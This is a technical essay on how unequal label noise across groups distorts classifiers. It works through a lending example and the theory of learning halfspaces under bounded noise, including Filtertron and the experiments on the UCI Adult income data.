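Treating these results as a gain in accuracy assumes that higher figures are closer to the truth, which is reasonable for illicit drugs given the urine test results. If so, people conceal less when they feel safer. This does not establish Chen and colleagues' suggestion that groups with less trust in an institution have higher error rates. Testing that would require measuring trust, changing it, and checking each group's answers against records. Karlan and Zinman had the records but left the role of trust open. Researchers cannot simply assign people to trust a bank, but they could vary who sees the answers and how credible the promise of confidentiality is.

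Guinnane objects more fundamentally to explanations based on trust, arguing that in commercial dealings the word adds nothing to two plainer ideas: what each side knows about the other, and what each can do if the other cheats. A borrower may hide a debt after correctly working out that the lender would refuse the loan if it knew. If borrowers hide debts for this reason, a lender would get more accurate answers by changing how it uses them than by improving its reputation. The objection is persuasive for loan applications but less so for surveys, where respondents have little to gain by lying. The trust explanation is plausible but largely untested. The experiments on the Adult data do not depend on it, because Chen and colleagues flipped those labels themselves.

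## How errors in one group's labels change predictions for another group

A standard classifier learns one set of weights from everyone's records, so errors in one group's labels can cause bad predictions for another group whose labels are all correct. The example below uses invented numbers to keep the calculation short.

### Ten thousand borrowers

Suppose a lender has records of 10,000 past borrowers and counts those who actually repaid as qualified. In the majority group, 2,250 of 9,000 borrowers are qualified, a base rate of 25%. In the minority group, 125 of 1,000 are qualified, a base rate of 12.5%. One yes/no feature, whether the borrower has a steady job, matches the true label exactly, so accepting everyone with a steady job classifies every borrower correctly.

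The minority's recorded labels are all correct. Each majority label flips with probability 0.4, whichever way it started. On average, 1,350 of the 2,250 qualified majority borrowers keep their positive record, and 2,700 of the 6,750 unqualified ones wrongly gain one. (In any one draw these counts would typically be off by 20 to 40 people, too few to affect what follows.)

The lender fits a logistic regression with an intercept that applies to everyone, a weight for having a steady job, and a weight for belonging to the minority. The regression has no regularisation, so large weights are not penalised. The lender accepts anyone whose fitted probability is above one half.

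### The three equations

At the best-fitting weights of a logistic regression, the fitted probabilities of the people who have a given yes/no feature add up to the number of those people recorded as positive. *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (2022) derives this for a wider family of models, and *Topics in Probability, Parametric Estimation and Stochastic Calculus* (2025) gives the logistic case as xᵀ(y − p) = 0, where x is the table of features, y the recorded labels and p the fitted probabilities. Wüthrich (2026) points out in *The Balance Property* that the match for the overall total comes from the fitting procedure and holds however the data arose. So if label errors make a recorded total wrong, the fitted probabilities add up to that wrong total.

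Let A₁ and A₀ be the fitted probabilities for qualified and unqualified majority borrowers, and let B₁ and B₀ be the same probabilities for minority borrowers. The three weights give three equations.

- Everybody: 2,250A₁ + 6,750A₀ + 125B₁ + 875B₀ = 4,175
- People with a steady job: 2,250A₁ + 125B₁ = 1,475
- The minority: 125B₁ + 875B₀ = 125

There are four unknowns, so we need one more condition, which comes from the form of the model. In logistic regression, a weight multiplies the odds, p/(1 − p), by a fixed factor. The steady job has only one weight, so it must multiply the odds by the same factor in both groups.

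The three equations let us write everything in terms of B₁:

- B₀ = (1 − B₁)/7
- A₁ = (1,475 − 125B₁)/2,250
- A₀ = (2,575 + 125B₁)/6,750

We can then try values of B₁ until a steady job multiplies the odds by the same factor in both groups. At B₁ = 0.20, the factor is 1.9 in the minority and 2.9 in the majority. At B₁ = 0.30, the factors are 3.9 and 2.8. At B₁ = 0.253, both are 2.84.

| Borrowers | Number | Share with a positive record | Fitted probability | Decision |
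|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified majority | 2,250 | 0.60 | 0.64 | Accept |
| Unqualified majority | 6,750 | 0.40 | 0.39 | Reject |
| Qualified minority | 125 | 1.00 | 0.25 | Reject |
| Unqualified minority | 875 | 0.00 | 0.11 | Reject |

The lender rejects every qualified member of the minority, although their records contain no errors, and makes no mistakes in the majority, where 40% of the records are wrong. The classifier classifies 98.75% of all borrowers correctly, so the problem is hard to detect from overall accuracy. Training on more data of the same kind would not change the result.

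### The flattened coefficient and the group coefficient

In the majority's records, the odds of a positive label are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 for people with a steady job and 0.4/0.6 = 0.67 for people without one. A steady job therefore multiplies the odds by only 2.25, although it fully determines the true label. The minority's labels are clean, so in their records the multiplier is unlimited. But the model has one coefficient for both groups, and nine-tenths of the data come from the majority. The minority's labels raise the multiplier only to 2.84, so the model underestimates the effect of a steady job for the minority too.

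Epidemiologists call this flattening bias towards the null, because the estimated effect moves towards no effect. *Estimating a Logistic Discrimination Functions* reports that it generally results from ignoring mislabelled training cases in logistic models. According to *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes*, the direction of the bias is predictable when the errors are unrelated to treatment or any other variable in the analysis, and two case studies in the paper underestimated treatment effects for this reason. *Impact of Imperfect Disease Detection on the Identification of Risk Factors* simulated a case closer to the loan example, in which tests missed disease at different rates in two sets of farms or herds. With a true odds ratio of 5, logistic regression underestimated the risk factor's effect, but the underestimate stayed within 20% if detection was at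 least 75% in one set, even when it was only about 25% in the other. Enough good records in one part of the data can therefore partly make up for bad ones elsewhere.

The second step involves the minority's own coefficient. The third equation forces the average fitted probability in the minority to equal its recorded base rate, 12.5%. The steady job now makes only a modest difference, so both minority scores stay fairly close to that average. For a qualified member to reach one half, B₀ would have to be 1/14 and the steady job would have to multiply the odds by 13, but it multiplies them by only 2.84. For a base rate π below one half, the required factor is (2 − 3π)/π, which rises steeply as π falls.

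The intercept is −0.463. A steady job, the only feature that matters, adds 1.045 to a borrower's score, and minority membership subtracts a larger amount, 1.662. A qualified majority borrower therefore scores 0.582, which is above the threshold of zero, while a qualified minority borrower scores −1.080, which is below it.

Minimizing logistic loss produces this result because including the group coefficient lowers the total loss from 6,532 to 6,338. Within the minority, the coefficient reduces the loss on the 875 unqualified borrowers from 382 to 99, which outweighs the increase from 60 to 172 on the 125 qualified borrowers, even though the decisions for those 125 become wrong. A learner that minimized the number of mistakes would prefer the perfect rule, which disagrees with about 3,600 of the recorded labels, all in the majority, to the fitted rule, which disagrees with about 3,725.

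The group coefficient also keeps one common audit from detecting the problem. The average score in the minority is 12.5%, exactly the true repayment rate, so comparing average scores with outcomes would show no error there. *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* reports a real example, in which a Poisson regression of workers' compensation claims had an average error of zero for women and for men on its training data. Poisson and logistic regression belong to the same family, and any model of this kind with a group indicator passes this test on the data used to fit it, so passing is no evidence that the model's decisions are right.

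Chen and colleagues explain their Adult results slightly differently. Most people in that dataset have low incomes, so random flips create more false high incomes than false low ones. People in the noisy groups then appear richer on average, which may bias the learner against predicting high incomes in the group with clean labels. In the loan example, flips also raise the majority's recorded repayment rate, from 25% to 45%, but the effect on the minority does not depend on this rise. If half the majority were qualified, flips in the two directions would cancel and the recorded rate would stay at 50%, yet qualified minority borrowers would score 0.245, slightly worse than before. A separate group coefficient would not undo the flattening, although it can absorb any shift in the majority's average.

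Khani and Liang found that noisy features also flatten the slope of a linear model. If the model includes group membership, the group coefficient makes up the difference in averages, as in the loan example. Each group's average error is then zero, but two people with the same true ability get different predictions because they belong to different groups. When Khani and Liang added noise to the features of real datasets on crime, law students and school pupils, the weight on group membership grew wherever the groups had different averages. In the loan example, the labels are noisy instead of the features, and a cut-off turns the difference in scores into rejections.

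### When the minority's decisions change

Weaker noise in the majority does less damage, as the same calculation shows for other noise rates.

| Majority noise rate | Weight of steady job | Weight of minority membership | Score of qualified majority | Score of qualified minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.59 | −1.14 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| 0.2 | 2.98 | −1.28 | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| 0.3 | 1.92 | −1.45 | 0.73 | 0.39 |
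| 0.4 | 1.05 | −1.66 | 0.64 | 0.25 |

When the noise rate rises above about 0.236, the score of the qualified minority applicants falls below one half, and the lender goes from accepting all 125 of them to accepting none. This happens all at once only because the 125 have identical features. Real applicants differ, so more noise would push them below the cut-off a few at a time. A two-way noise rate of 24% is also high, and the example does not show that real lenders' records contain this many errors.

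The direction of the errors also matters. If qualified majority borrowers lost their positive records with probability 0.4 but unqualified ones never gained one, the model could fit all four recorded rates and would classify everybody correctly. The same would be true if the only errors were false positives. Both results require a perfect feature. With an imperfect one, one-sided errors flatten the coefficient too, as in the simulation of missed animal disease. Under-recording within the minority itself works differently and is covered in a later section.

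### Changing one premise at a time

Suppose the minority's labels flip with probability 0.4, the same as the majority's. In both groups, 60% of qualified people and 40% of unqualified people are then recorded as qualified. The model can match these rates with a group coefficient of zero, and every decision is correct. Making the minority's labels noisier therefore corrects the decisions for its 125 qualified members. A flip rate of about 26% in the minority is enough to do this.

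*Can Less be More?* (Liu and Wang, 2021) proposes adding noise to the cleaner group's labels until the two groups' noise rates match. This avoids having to estimate each rate exactly, but a lender using the method needs more data. A lender who knew which records were reliable would have better uses for that knowledge than adding errors to those records.

Fitting a separate model to each group also makes every decision correct. The majority's model gives scores of 0.6 and 0.4, and the minority's separates its members perfectly. Adding a fourth weight to the joint model, for having a steady job and belonging to the minority, has the same result because the feature's effect can then differ between groups. *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning* (2017) develops separate classifiers as a general approach. The main difficulty is that a small group may have too few records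 to train on, so the paper proposes transfer learning, which uses another group's data to help train the small group's model. In the loan example, a minority model that relied heavily on the majority's data would also pick up the flattened coefficient.

Without a group indicator, everybody with a steady job scores 1,475/2,375 = 0.62 and everybody else scores 2,700/7,625 = 0.35. All decisions are correct, but only because the data contain no proxy feature, meaning one that partly reveals group membership. Suppose the lender also records whether applicants live in a district that is home to 90% of the minority and 5% of the majority, regardless of qualifications. If the model uses this feature in place of the group indicator, qualified residents of the district score 0.42, so the lender rejects 90% of the qualified minority and 5% of the qualified majority. Deleting the group column is therefore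 a weak safeguard. When Chen and colleagues removed race from the Adult data, logistic regression still rejected more high-income African Americans as the noise in other people's labels increased.

**Equal base rates.** If 250 of the 1,000 minority borrowers are qualified, both groups have a base rate of 25%. The score for qualified minority borrowers rises from 0.25 to 0.43, which is still too low for the lender to accept any of them. The noise rate at which the decisions switch rises from 0.236 to about 0.346. The decisions depend more on how far the minority's base rate lies below the cut-off than on how it compares with the majority's. At 40% noise, the lender would accept qualified minority borrowers only if the minority's base rate were at least about 31%.

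A high base rate in the minority group reverses the error. If 875 of the 1,000 minority borrowers were qualified, the 125 unqualified ones would score about 0.75 and all get loans. The flattened coefficient pulls each borrower's score towards the group's average, so it harms borrowers who are more qualified than that average and helps those who are less qualified. When a positive prediction is harmful, as with a prediction of reoffending, the flattening harms low-risk members of a group with a high recorded rate.

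A larger clean minority has more influence on the shared coefficient, but the effect is surprisingly small. With 3,000 minority borrowers out of 10,000, and the same 12.5% base rate, the qualified ones score 0.35. With 5,000, they score 0.49. The lender would accept them only once the group made up about 51% of all borrowers and was no longer a minority. At 30% noise, the necessary share is lower, about 32%. Size therefore offers some protection when the noise is moderate, but the records still need fixing.

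The fitted scores rank people correctly within each group, so any cut-off between 0.11 and 0.25 would classify the minority perfectly, and any between 0.39 and 0.64 would do the same for the majority. These ranges do not overlap, so no single cut-off classifies both groups perfectly. Lowering the common cut-off to 0.2 would accept the 125 qualified minority borrowers, but also all 6,750 unqualified members of the majority.

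The harm in this example requires a feature coefficient that both groups share, much noisier labels in the majority than in the minority, a low minority base rate, and a fixed common cut-off. The model must also be able to tell the groups apart, directly or through a proxy. Under these conditions, ordinary fitting causes the harm without a fairness rule. In a case constructed by Wang and colleagues, by contrast, one group's noise harms another group with clean labels because the lender or employer requires equal true positive rates in the recorded data.

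### Would a more flexible model avoid the problem?

In this example, the problem comes from using a very simple model. A decision tree could treat each of the four kinds of borrower separately. It would estimate their recorded rates as 0.6, 0.4, 1 and 0, and a cut-off of one half would then give the right decision every time, as the result of Menon and colleagues on two-way noise implies. Chen and colleagues also tested random forests, which combine many decision trees, on the Adult data. In the group with clean labels, the forests identified about as many of the high earners as the researchers' own noise-tolerant method did.

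The rule itself can be simple. "Accept everyone with a steady job" is a halfspace, and the three-weight model can express it. But the model cannot express the pattern of recorded probabilities, in which the feature has a weak effect in one group and a decisive effect in the other. Logistic regression is fitted to those probabilities as closely as the model allows, and this makes its decisions wrong. We can fix this with either a model flexible enough to match the probabilities or a training method less sensitive to unequal noise. The next section discusses such training methods and describes a simulation in which noise in one part of the data sends logistic regression in almost the wrong direction.

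Flexible models also need a lot of data. Twenty yes/no features allow more than a million combinations, and the lender has only 125 qualified minority borrowers. No learner can estimate a separate rate for every combination from so few people, so practical models have to assume that what holds for some people also holds for others. Regularisation does this by shrinking differences supported by little evidence, such as the minority's distinct response to a feature. A model that looks flexible may therefore share coefficients across groups in practice.

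At the other extreme, a model with enough capacity can memorise records. If every borrower had a unique combination of features and the model reproduced each label, it would be right about all the past minority borrowers and wrong about 40% of the majority, so the harm would move to the group with the noisy labels. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (Liu, 2021) analyses such memorisation in models like deep neural networks and finds that its harm differs between common and rare cases. The usual remedies for noisy labels also affect the two unequally.

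*Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017) found that image classifiers could tolerate almost any amount of label noise if they had enough clean labels. The noise was not adversarial, and clean labels always gave better results than the same number of noisy ones. The need for enough clean labels is difficult to meet for a small group, because a dataset can contain plenty of them overall but very few for qualified members of the minority. As the loan example shows, that shortage would hardly change average accuracy.

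## Learning a linear rule when the noise rate varies from person to person

Suppose an algorithm finds a good rule even though 40% of all labels, picked at random, are wrong. Chen and colleagues point out that the algorithm can do much worse after someone corrects the labels in one part of the data, even though the corrected data contain more information.

*Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin* (Chandrasekaran, Kontonis and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to algorithms that are tailored too closely to the assumption of uniform noise. When the noise rate is the same for everyone, a person's recorded label depends only on which side of the true boundary they are on. When the rate varies, records are more reliable in some places than in others, and this pattern can move the fitted boundary.

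### A simulation with two clouds of points

Chen and colleagues demonstrate the problem with artificial data that have two features. Half of the points come from a Gaussian cloud with a variance of 1 in every direction. The other half come from a long, thin cloud with the same centre. Its variance is 8 along the first coordinate and 0.024 along the second, with a covariance of 0.1. Its points typically lie about 2.8 from the centre along the first coordinate and 0.15 along the second. The researchers flipped labels with probability η only where the second coordinate was above 0.3.

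For each η from 0.05 to 0.45, in steps of 0.05, they drew 1,250 points, trained on 1,000 and tested on 250, and repeated this 50 times. The test labels were noisy too. They then reran the experiment with uniform noise at the same rate.

Under uniform noise, logistic regression was about as accurate as Filtertron, the researchers' own noise-tolerant method, especially at high noise rates. It was significantly worse under the restricted noise, which flips labels only for points whose second coordinate is above 0.3, even though far fewer labels were wrong. Only about 20% of the points are in that region, so at η = 0.45 the restricted noise flips about 9% of all labels, compared with 45% for uniform noise. Random forests did well under both kinds of noise.

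Chen and colleagues give the true direction as (1, 0), which would make the label depend on the sign of the first coordinate. This is probably a slip, because with that direction the flips would affect positives and negatives almost equally and hardly turn the fitted line. Their explanation is that the cleaner part of the data lies mostly at right angles to the true direction, which fits (0, 1). The rest of this account therefore assumes that the true direction is (0, 1) and the label is the sign of the second coordinate.

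In the thin cloud, the second coordinate determines the label but is tiny, so logistic regression needs a large weight on it to get these points right. The round cloud keeps the weight small because 38% of its points have a second coordinate above 0.3, and a large weight would produce a very large loss on each of these points with a flipped label. This is the same flattening as in the loan example.

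The thin cloud also has a misleading correlation of 0.23 between its two coordinates, so a point with a positive first coordinate has a positive label 57% of the time. Given the second coordinate, the first adds no information about the label, but its values are about 18 times larger, so even a small weight on it can decide the prediction. A boundary tilted by 7 degrees misclassifies about 31% of the thin cloud and only 4% of the round one. Chen and colleagues describe the directions that logistic regression finds as close to orthogonal to the true one, but a much smaller tilt is enough to cause many errors in the thin cloud.

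### The LeakyReLU loss

Minimising the LeakyReLU loss failed in the simulation in the same way as logistic regression. This loss is simple enough to show exactly what goes wrong.

Let D be a person's distance from the boundary of the current rule. The loss is (1 − λ)D if the rule disagrees with the person's recorded label, and −λD, a reward, if it agrees. The value of λ is fixed in advance, normally at the highest noise rate that anyone in the data might have. The weights must have length at most 1, because otherwise doubling them would double every reward.

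Now let e be the probability that the rule disagrees with this person's record. The expected loss is

e(1 − λ)D − (1 − e)λD = (e − λ)D.

*Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos, 2019) uses this identity to connect the loss with the error rate. Minimising the loss would be the same as minimising the number of mistakes if not for the factor D, which gives people far from the boundary more weight than people close to it.

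This does little harm under uniform noise. If everybody's noise rate is 0.4 and λ is 0.4, a correctly classified person has e = 0.4 and contributes zero at any distance from the boundary, while a misclassified person has e = 0.6 and contributes 0.2D. The true rule therefore has a loss of zero, the lowest possible. When some people have clean labels, each of them contributes −0.4D if correctly classified, so a rule can lower its loss by moving its boundary away from them, even if it then misclassifies others.

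An example with six people shows this. Suppose the true label is positive whenever the second feature is positive. One person has features (4, 3) and five have features (−0.2, 0.1), so all six are truly positive. The true rule has weights (0, 1), and a tilted rule has weights (0.8, 0.6).

| | True rule | Tilted rule |
|---|---|---|
| Distant person | Correct, at distance 3 | Correct, at distance 5 |
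| Five others | Correct, at distance 0.1 | Wrong, at distance 0.1 |
| Total loss if all labels have 40% noise | 0 | 0.1 |
| Total loss if all labels are clean | −1.4 | −1.7 |

With 40% noise, the loss favours the true rule. With no noise, it favours a rule that gets five of the six people wrong. The lowest possible loss on the clean labels is about −1.8, and a rule that gets the same five people wrong achieves it.

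An analyst who knew that these labels were clean could set λ to zero, and the true rule would again have the lowest loss. But λ has to be at least as high as the highest noise rate anywhere in the data. If it were lower, the true rule would have a positive loss wherever the noise rate exceeded λ. Noise in one group can therefore distort the loss for another group, because both share the same λ. In the simulation, at 40% noise, the line through the centre that minimises the expected LeakyReLU loss tilts by about 7 degrees, the angle used above.

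### Why no fixed convex loss works in general

Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that no convex loss works on all data. Their theorem covers any convex loss that falls as a record moves further onto the correct side of the boundary, including the logistic loss.

The theorem uses the margin γ, which is the distance from the true boundary to the nearest person when the features are scaled so that nobody's feature vector is longer than 1. For every such penalty, there are data with bounded noise and a perfect halfspace on which the minimiser misclassifies a share η/(8γ) of the people, up to one half. With a noise ceiling η of 10% and a margin of 0.05, that share is 25%. Halving the margin raises it to 50%, which is no better than guessing.

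The proof has two cases, each needing only two kinds of people. In the first, the penalty is much steeper on the wrong side of the boundary than on the right side. Most people are far from the true boundary and have noisy labels, while a few are close to it and have clean ones. The penalty for a flipped label grows with its distance from the fitted boundary, so the minimiser turns away from the true direction and leaves the few close people on the wrong side. In the second case, the penalty keeps falling noticeably for people who are already on the right side. Here all the labels can be correct and the boundary still turns, because turning it lowers the penalty for distant people, as in the table above.

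Every such loss therefore fails on some dataset, though it may do well on others. The proof also limits the weights to length 1. Without that limit, logistic regression could make its weights as large as necessary and would perfectly classify the data whose labels are all correct. Removing the limit does not always solve the problem, however, because the lender's model in the loan example had no such limit and still failed.

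### Filtertron

The same 2019 paper gives the first efficient method with a useful guarantee under bounded noise. Before it, nobody knew an efficient way to get the error below 49% when the noise ceiling was 1%, even for rules as simple as "at least one of these features is present". Robert Sloan had raised the question in 1988.

The method starts by minimising the LeakyReLU loss. The resulting rule may be poor overall, but its average loss is negative. Since the loss is (e − λ)D, a negative average requires the rule to do reasonably well on people far from its boundary. The algorithm finds a distance beyond which the error is acceptable, keeps the rule's decisions there, and starts again with everyone else. The result is a list of halfspaces, each applied to a different part of the data.

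Chen and colleagues wanted a single halfspace, which is easier to interpret. Their method, Filtertron, concentrates on people close to the boundary, where the LeakyReLU loss gives mistakes too little weight. It starts from arbitrary weights, with λ slightly above the noise ceiling η, and repeats these steps:

1. Measure the current rule's error on a separate set of records. If it is below η + ε/2, where ε is a tolerance chosen in advance, stop and return the rule.
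2. Sort the training records by their distance from the current boundary. Look at every band around the boundary that contains at least a minimum share of the records, set in proportion to ε, and compute the average LeakyReLU loss in each.
3. Choose the band with the highest average loss.
4. Move the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the loss in that band fastest. If they are now longer than 1, scale them back.

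The true rule has a negative expected loss in every band, because its error rate is at most η everywhere and λ is higher than η. A rule whose error is too high has a band in which its expected loss is zero or more. The true rule has a lower loss in that band, and because the loss is convex, a small enough gradient descent step there brings the weights closer to the true ones.

Chen and colleagues show that each step before the algorithm succeeds adds at least γε/8 to a running total. A standard result on gradient descent limits this total to 1.5√T after T steps. Both bounds can hold only if T is at most 144/(γε)², so the algorithm must find an acceptable rule by the time T exceeds this value.

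In the six-person example with clean labels, suppose Filtertron starts from the tilted rule. The distant person is at distance 5, and the five misclassified people are at distance 0.1. The average loss is 0.06 in a band that contains only those five, but negative over all six. Filtertron selects the narrow band, so the distant person has no influence on the step. With the step sizes in Chen and colleagues' proof, which shrink as 1/√t at step t, six steps are enough to classify everyone correctly.

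This does not contradict the theorem about convex losses, because Filtertron does not minimise one fixed loss. The band changes whenever the rule does.

### The guarantee

If some halfspace predicts everyone's true label correctly with margin γ, and no noise rate exceeds η, Filtertron returns a halfspace with an error of at most η + ε with high probability. The algorithm needs the upper bound η, but not each group's noise rate or even a list of the groups. A later section covers corrections that need the separate rates. Chen and colleagues also give a slower method that does not need a margin.

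The guarantee measures error as disagreement with the recorded labels, so it is hard to interpret when η is high. In the simulation at η = 0.45, the true rule disagrees with only about 9% of the records. The guarantee allows 45% plus ε, and Chen and colleagues set ε to 0.05, which brings the total to 50%, the same as random guessing. The proof may also need far more steps than anyone would run. With a margin of 0.1 and ε = 0.05, it allows for 5.8 million, while the researchers ran 2,000. The theorem therefore does not explain Filtertron's good results in the simulation, which are evidence of how it behaves in practice.

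### Why efficient methods stop at the noise ceiling

It would be better to guarantee an error close to that of the best halfspace, whose error equals the average noise rate rather than the maximum. The obstacle is computation rather than the amount of data. Diakonikolas and Zarifis (2025), in *A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, recall that a learner with unlimited computing time could come within ε of the best error using about as many records as it would need with clean labels, as long as η is not close to one half.

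Most of the evidence concerns statistical-query algorithms, which use no individual records. Each query returns only an approximate average, such as the share of people with some combination of features and a positive label. According to Chen and colleagues, this model covers every known algorithm for bounded noise. They proved that a statistical-query algorithm needs more than a polynomial number of queries to get arbitrarily close to the best error. A polynomial number grows as a fixed power of the number of features, and computer scientists usually treat faster growth as impractical for large problems.

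Later results are stronger. *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2020) shows that no efficient statistical-query algorithm can guarantee an error below a constant fraction of η, even if the best halfspace makes almost no errors. *Optimal SQ Lower Bounds for Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2022) raises this bound to η itself. The bound of η holds even when every person's noise rate is either zero or η, as happens when one group has clean labels and everyone else's are equally noisy.

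Algorithms outside the statistical-query model are also unlikely to do better. In *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2022) assume that Learning with Errors, a problem on which some modern encryption relies, is as hard as cryptographers believe. Under that assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can in general get its error below a constant fraction of η, even if the best possible error is tiny.

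All of these are worst-case results, and they depend on how the features are distributed. *Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise Under Structured Distributions* (2020) describes a line of research on polynomial-time algorithms that can reach the best possible error when the features are spread evenly over a sphere, which is rarely true of data about people. Chen and colleagues' hardness result holds when the features are independent yes/no answers, each equally likely. Real populations don't fit that distribution either, but data about them do include yes/no features. The results also assume that the learner does not know whose labels are clean. A lender who knew that one group's records were reliable could learn from those records alone, if there were enough of them.

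A good classifier of another type also removes the obstacle. Chen and colleagues give an efficient procedure that turns any classifier into a halfspace whose error is at most ε higher. It applies the same kind of correction as Filtertron, but only to people on whom the classifier and the current halfspace disagree. If the classifier is clearly better overall, the halfspace must be wrong about most of those people, so there are errors to correct even when the noise ceiling is 49%. The classifier could be a random forest, since forests did well in the simulation. But the comparison is again between overall errors, so the halfspace could be less accurate than the forest for a small group.

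### Using fewer records

Since 2020, researchers have reduced the data needed for the same guarantee. Diakonikolas and Zarifis found a method that needs about 1/(γ²ε²) records, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues independently found another. The last column below gives each formula's value for a margin γ of 0.1 and ε = 0.05. The formulas leave out constants and logarithms, so only the ratios between rows are meaningful.

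| Method | Output | Records needed | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2019 | List of halfspaces | 1/(γ³ε⁵) | 3.2 billion |
| Chen and colleagues, 2020, fastest version | One halfspace | 1/(γ⁴ε³) | 80 million |
| Both 2025 papers | One halfspace | 1/(γ²ε²) | 40,000 |

The older methods need many records because they estimate a loss within a small region. If a band contains only 5% of the people, the other 95% of the records are useless for that estimate. The new methods use every record but divide each person's loss by D, the person's distance from the current boundary. Since the expected loss is (e − λ)D, dividing by D leaves e − λ and gives everyone equal weight.

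With clean labels, the tilted rule's loss on the distant person rises from −2 to −0.4, and its loss on each of the five misclassified people rises from 0.06 to 0.6. Its total loss rises from −1.7 to 2.6, so the rule no longer looks good.

Dividing by the distance from the boundary being learned would make the loss non-convex and hard to minimise, so both methods use distances from the previous boundary and recalculate them after each step. They also keep the divisor from falling much below the margin, since otherwise somebody almost on the boundary would have an enormous weight.

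Chandrasekaran and colleagues call their version the Perspectron. It takes one record at a time and shifts the weights towards classifying that record as labelled. At a noise ceiling of 40%, the shift is 1.2 units if the rule's prediction differs from the label and 0.8 if it matches, in each case divided by the distance plus γ. The number of records it needs matches the best known result for uniform noise, and there is evidence that no efficient algorithm can improve on 1/ε². Varying noise rates therefore no longer seem to increase the number of records needed to reach an error of η + ε. That target is less satisfactory under varying noise, however, because the best possible error may be far lower than η, whereas under uniform noise it equals η.

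The same paper relaxes the assumption that the features fully determine the true label. In the extended model, people close to the boundary may have uncertain outcomes, and the ceiling on the noise falls with distance from the boundary. The method then needs about 1/(γ²ε⁴) records, which is 16 million in the example above. The extended model is closer to lending, where applicants near the cut-off are hard to predict. But the ceiling depends only on distance from the boundary, so a group with noisy labels far from it could still exceed the ceiling.

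### Does the guarantee protect a small group?

The guarantee limits the total error, so a rule can satisfy it while misclassifying everyone in a small group. The UCI Adult dataset, used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, has realistic group sizes. African Americans make up 9.6% of the people in it, and high-income African Americans make up 1.2%. Suppose that the labels of African Americans are clean, everyone else's flip with probability 0.4, and some halfspace matches all the true labels.

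That halfspace disagrees with 0.904 × 0.4 = 36.2% of the recorded labels. The guarantee allows an error of 40% plus ε, which leaves room for mistakes on at least another 3.8% of the people. A rule that was otherwise perfect but rejected every high-income African American would have an error of 37.4%, which the theorem permits because it is below 40%. The theorem gives no better protection to the other two groups that Chen and colleagues studied.

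| Group with clean labels | Share of all people | High earners in the group, as a share of all people | Lowest possible error | Room below 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African Americans | 9.6% | 1.2% | 36.2% | 3.8 points |
| Women | 33.2% | 3.6% | 26.7% | 13.3 points |
| Immigrants | 10.3% | 2.0% | 35.9% | 4.1 points |

If the clean group's share of the population is s and everyone else's noise rate is η, the best rule has an error of (1 − s)η. This is sη below the guarantee's ceiling of η, because the clean group's labels add no error. Missing all the group's positives adds s times its base rate to the error. The classifier can therefore miss all of them and still meet the guarantee whenever the group's base rate is no higher than η. For African Americans in the Adult data, the base rate is 12.5%, so 13% noise in other people's labels is enough to allow this. A larger clean group gets no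 more protection, because both the gap and the added error are proportional to s.

At lower noise rates the guarantee could help in principle, but only if ε is very small. With 10% noise, a rule that misses all high-income African Americans exceeds the ceiling by only 0.24 percentage points, so the guarantee still allows that rule when ε is 0.25 points. At a margin of 0.1, even the newest methods would need roughly 16 million records to reach that ε, and the Adult dataset has 48,842.

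Diakonikolas and colleagues note that their 2019 algorithm achieves an error slightly below η when the best error is below η. In their proof, the gain is about γ²ξ²/16, where γ is the margin and ξ is the gap between η and the best error. For African Americans, with a margin of 0.1, the gain is about one in a million, which is far too small to matter.

All these figures are based on the assumption that some halfspace predicts every true label correctly. No halfspace does this for real incomes, so the theorem does not strictly apply to the Adult data.

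In the loan example, logistic regression rejected all 125 qualified minority borrowers and disagreed with 37.25% of the records. Filtertron stops as soon as the error is below 40% plus ε/2, so if it arrived at the same rule, it would return that rule without searching for a bad band.

If the algorithm did look for a band with positive loss, it would find one. With λ at 0.4, the majority borrowers, who are closest to the boundary, contribute nothing to the loss. The 125 rejected borrowers are the next closest, with scores of −1.08, and contribute 0.6 × 1.08 × 125 = 81. The 875 unqualified minority borrowers are furthest away, at −2.125, and contribute about −744. The loss over all 10,000 borrowers is therefore strongly negative and does not reveal the problem. The loss is positive in the band that leaves out the furthest group, and a step to reduce it would raise the scores of the 125 rejected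 borrowers.

The search for bad bands can thus help a small group with clean labels, although the theorem does not guarantee it. It helps most when the misclassified people are close to the boundary, with few other people in between. On the Adult data, Filtertron found more of the high earners in the clean groups than logistic regression did, but this is an experimental result, and the theorem does not rule out the opposite.

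## The experiments on the UCI Adult income data

Chen and colleagues used the Adult dataset to test how unequal label noise affects predictions about real people. The loan example and the theory behind Filtertron don't show this, because real features predict income only roughly. The researchers flipped the labels of people outside a chosen group and counted how many of that group's high earners each classifier still identified.

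### Where the records come from

Adult has 48,842 records, each describing one person by 14 attributes, including age, education, occupation, weekly hours, marital status, race, sex and native country. The label indicates whether the person's annual income was above $50,000, which is true for 23.9% of the records. Barry Becker extracted the records from the "1994 Census database", according to the dataset's page at the University of California, Irvine (*Adult*, 1996). He kept people over 16 who worked at least some hours a week and had an adjusted gross income of more than $100.

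In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) traced the UCI Adult records to the 1994 Current Population Survey, which covers about 60,000 households, and rebuilt the dataset from the original files. They found exact matches for 13 of Adult's 15 columns. By their count, more than 300 papers on algorithmic fairness had used the dataset.

The labels are therefore survey answers. Adult contains no second measurement of income, so later experiments treat any misreporting in 1994 as true. This probably matters little for Chen and colleagues' main result, because errors already in the data cannot explain a decline that appears as the researchers flip more labels.

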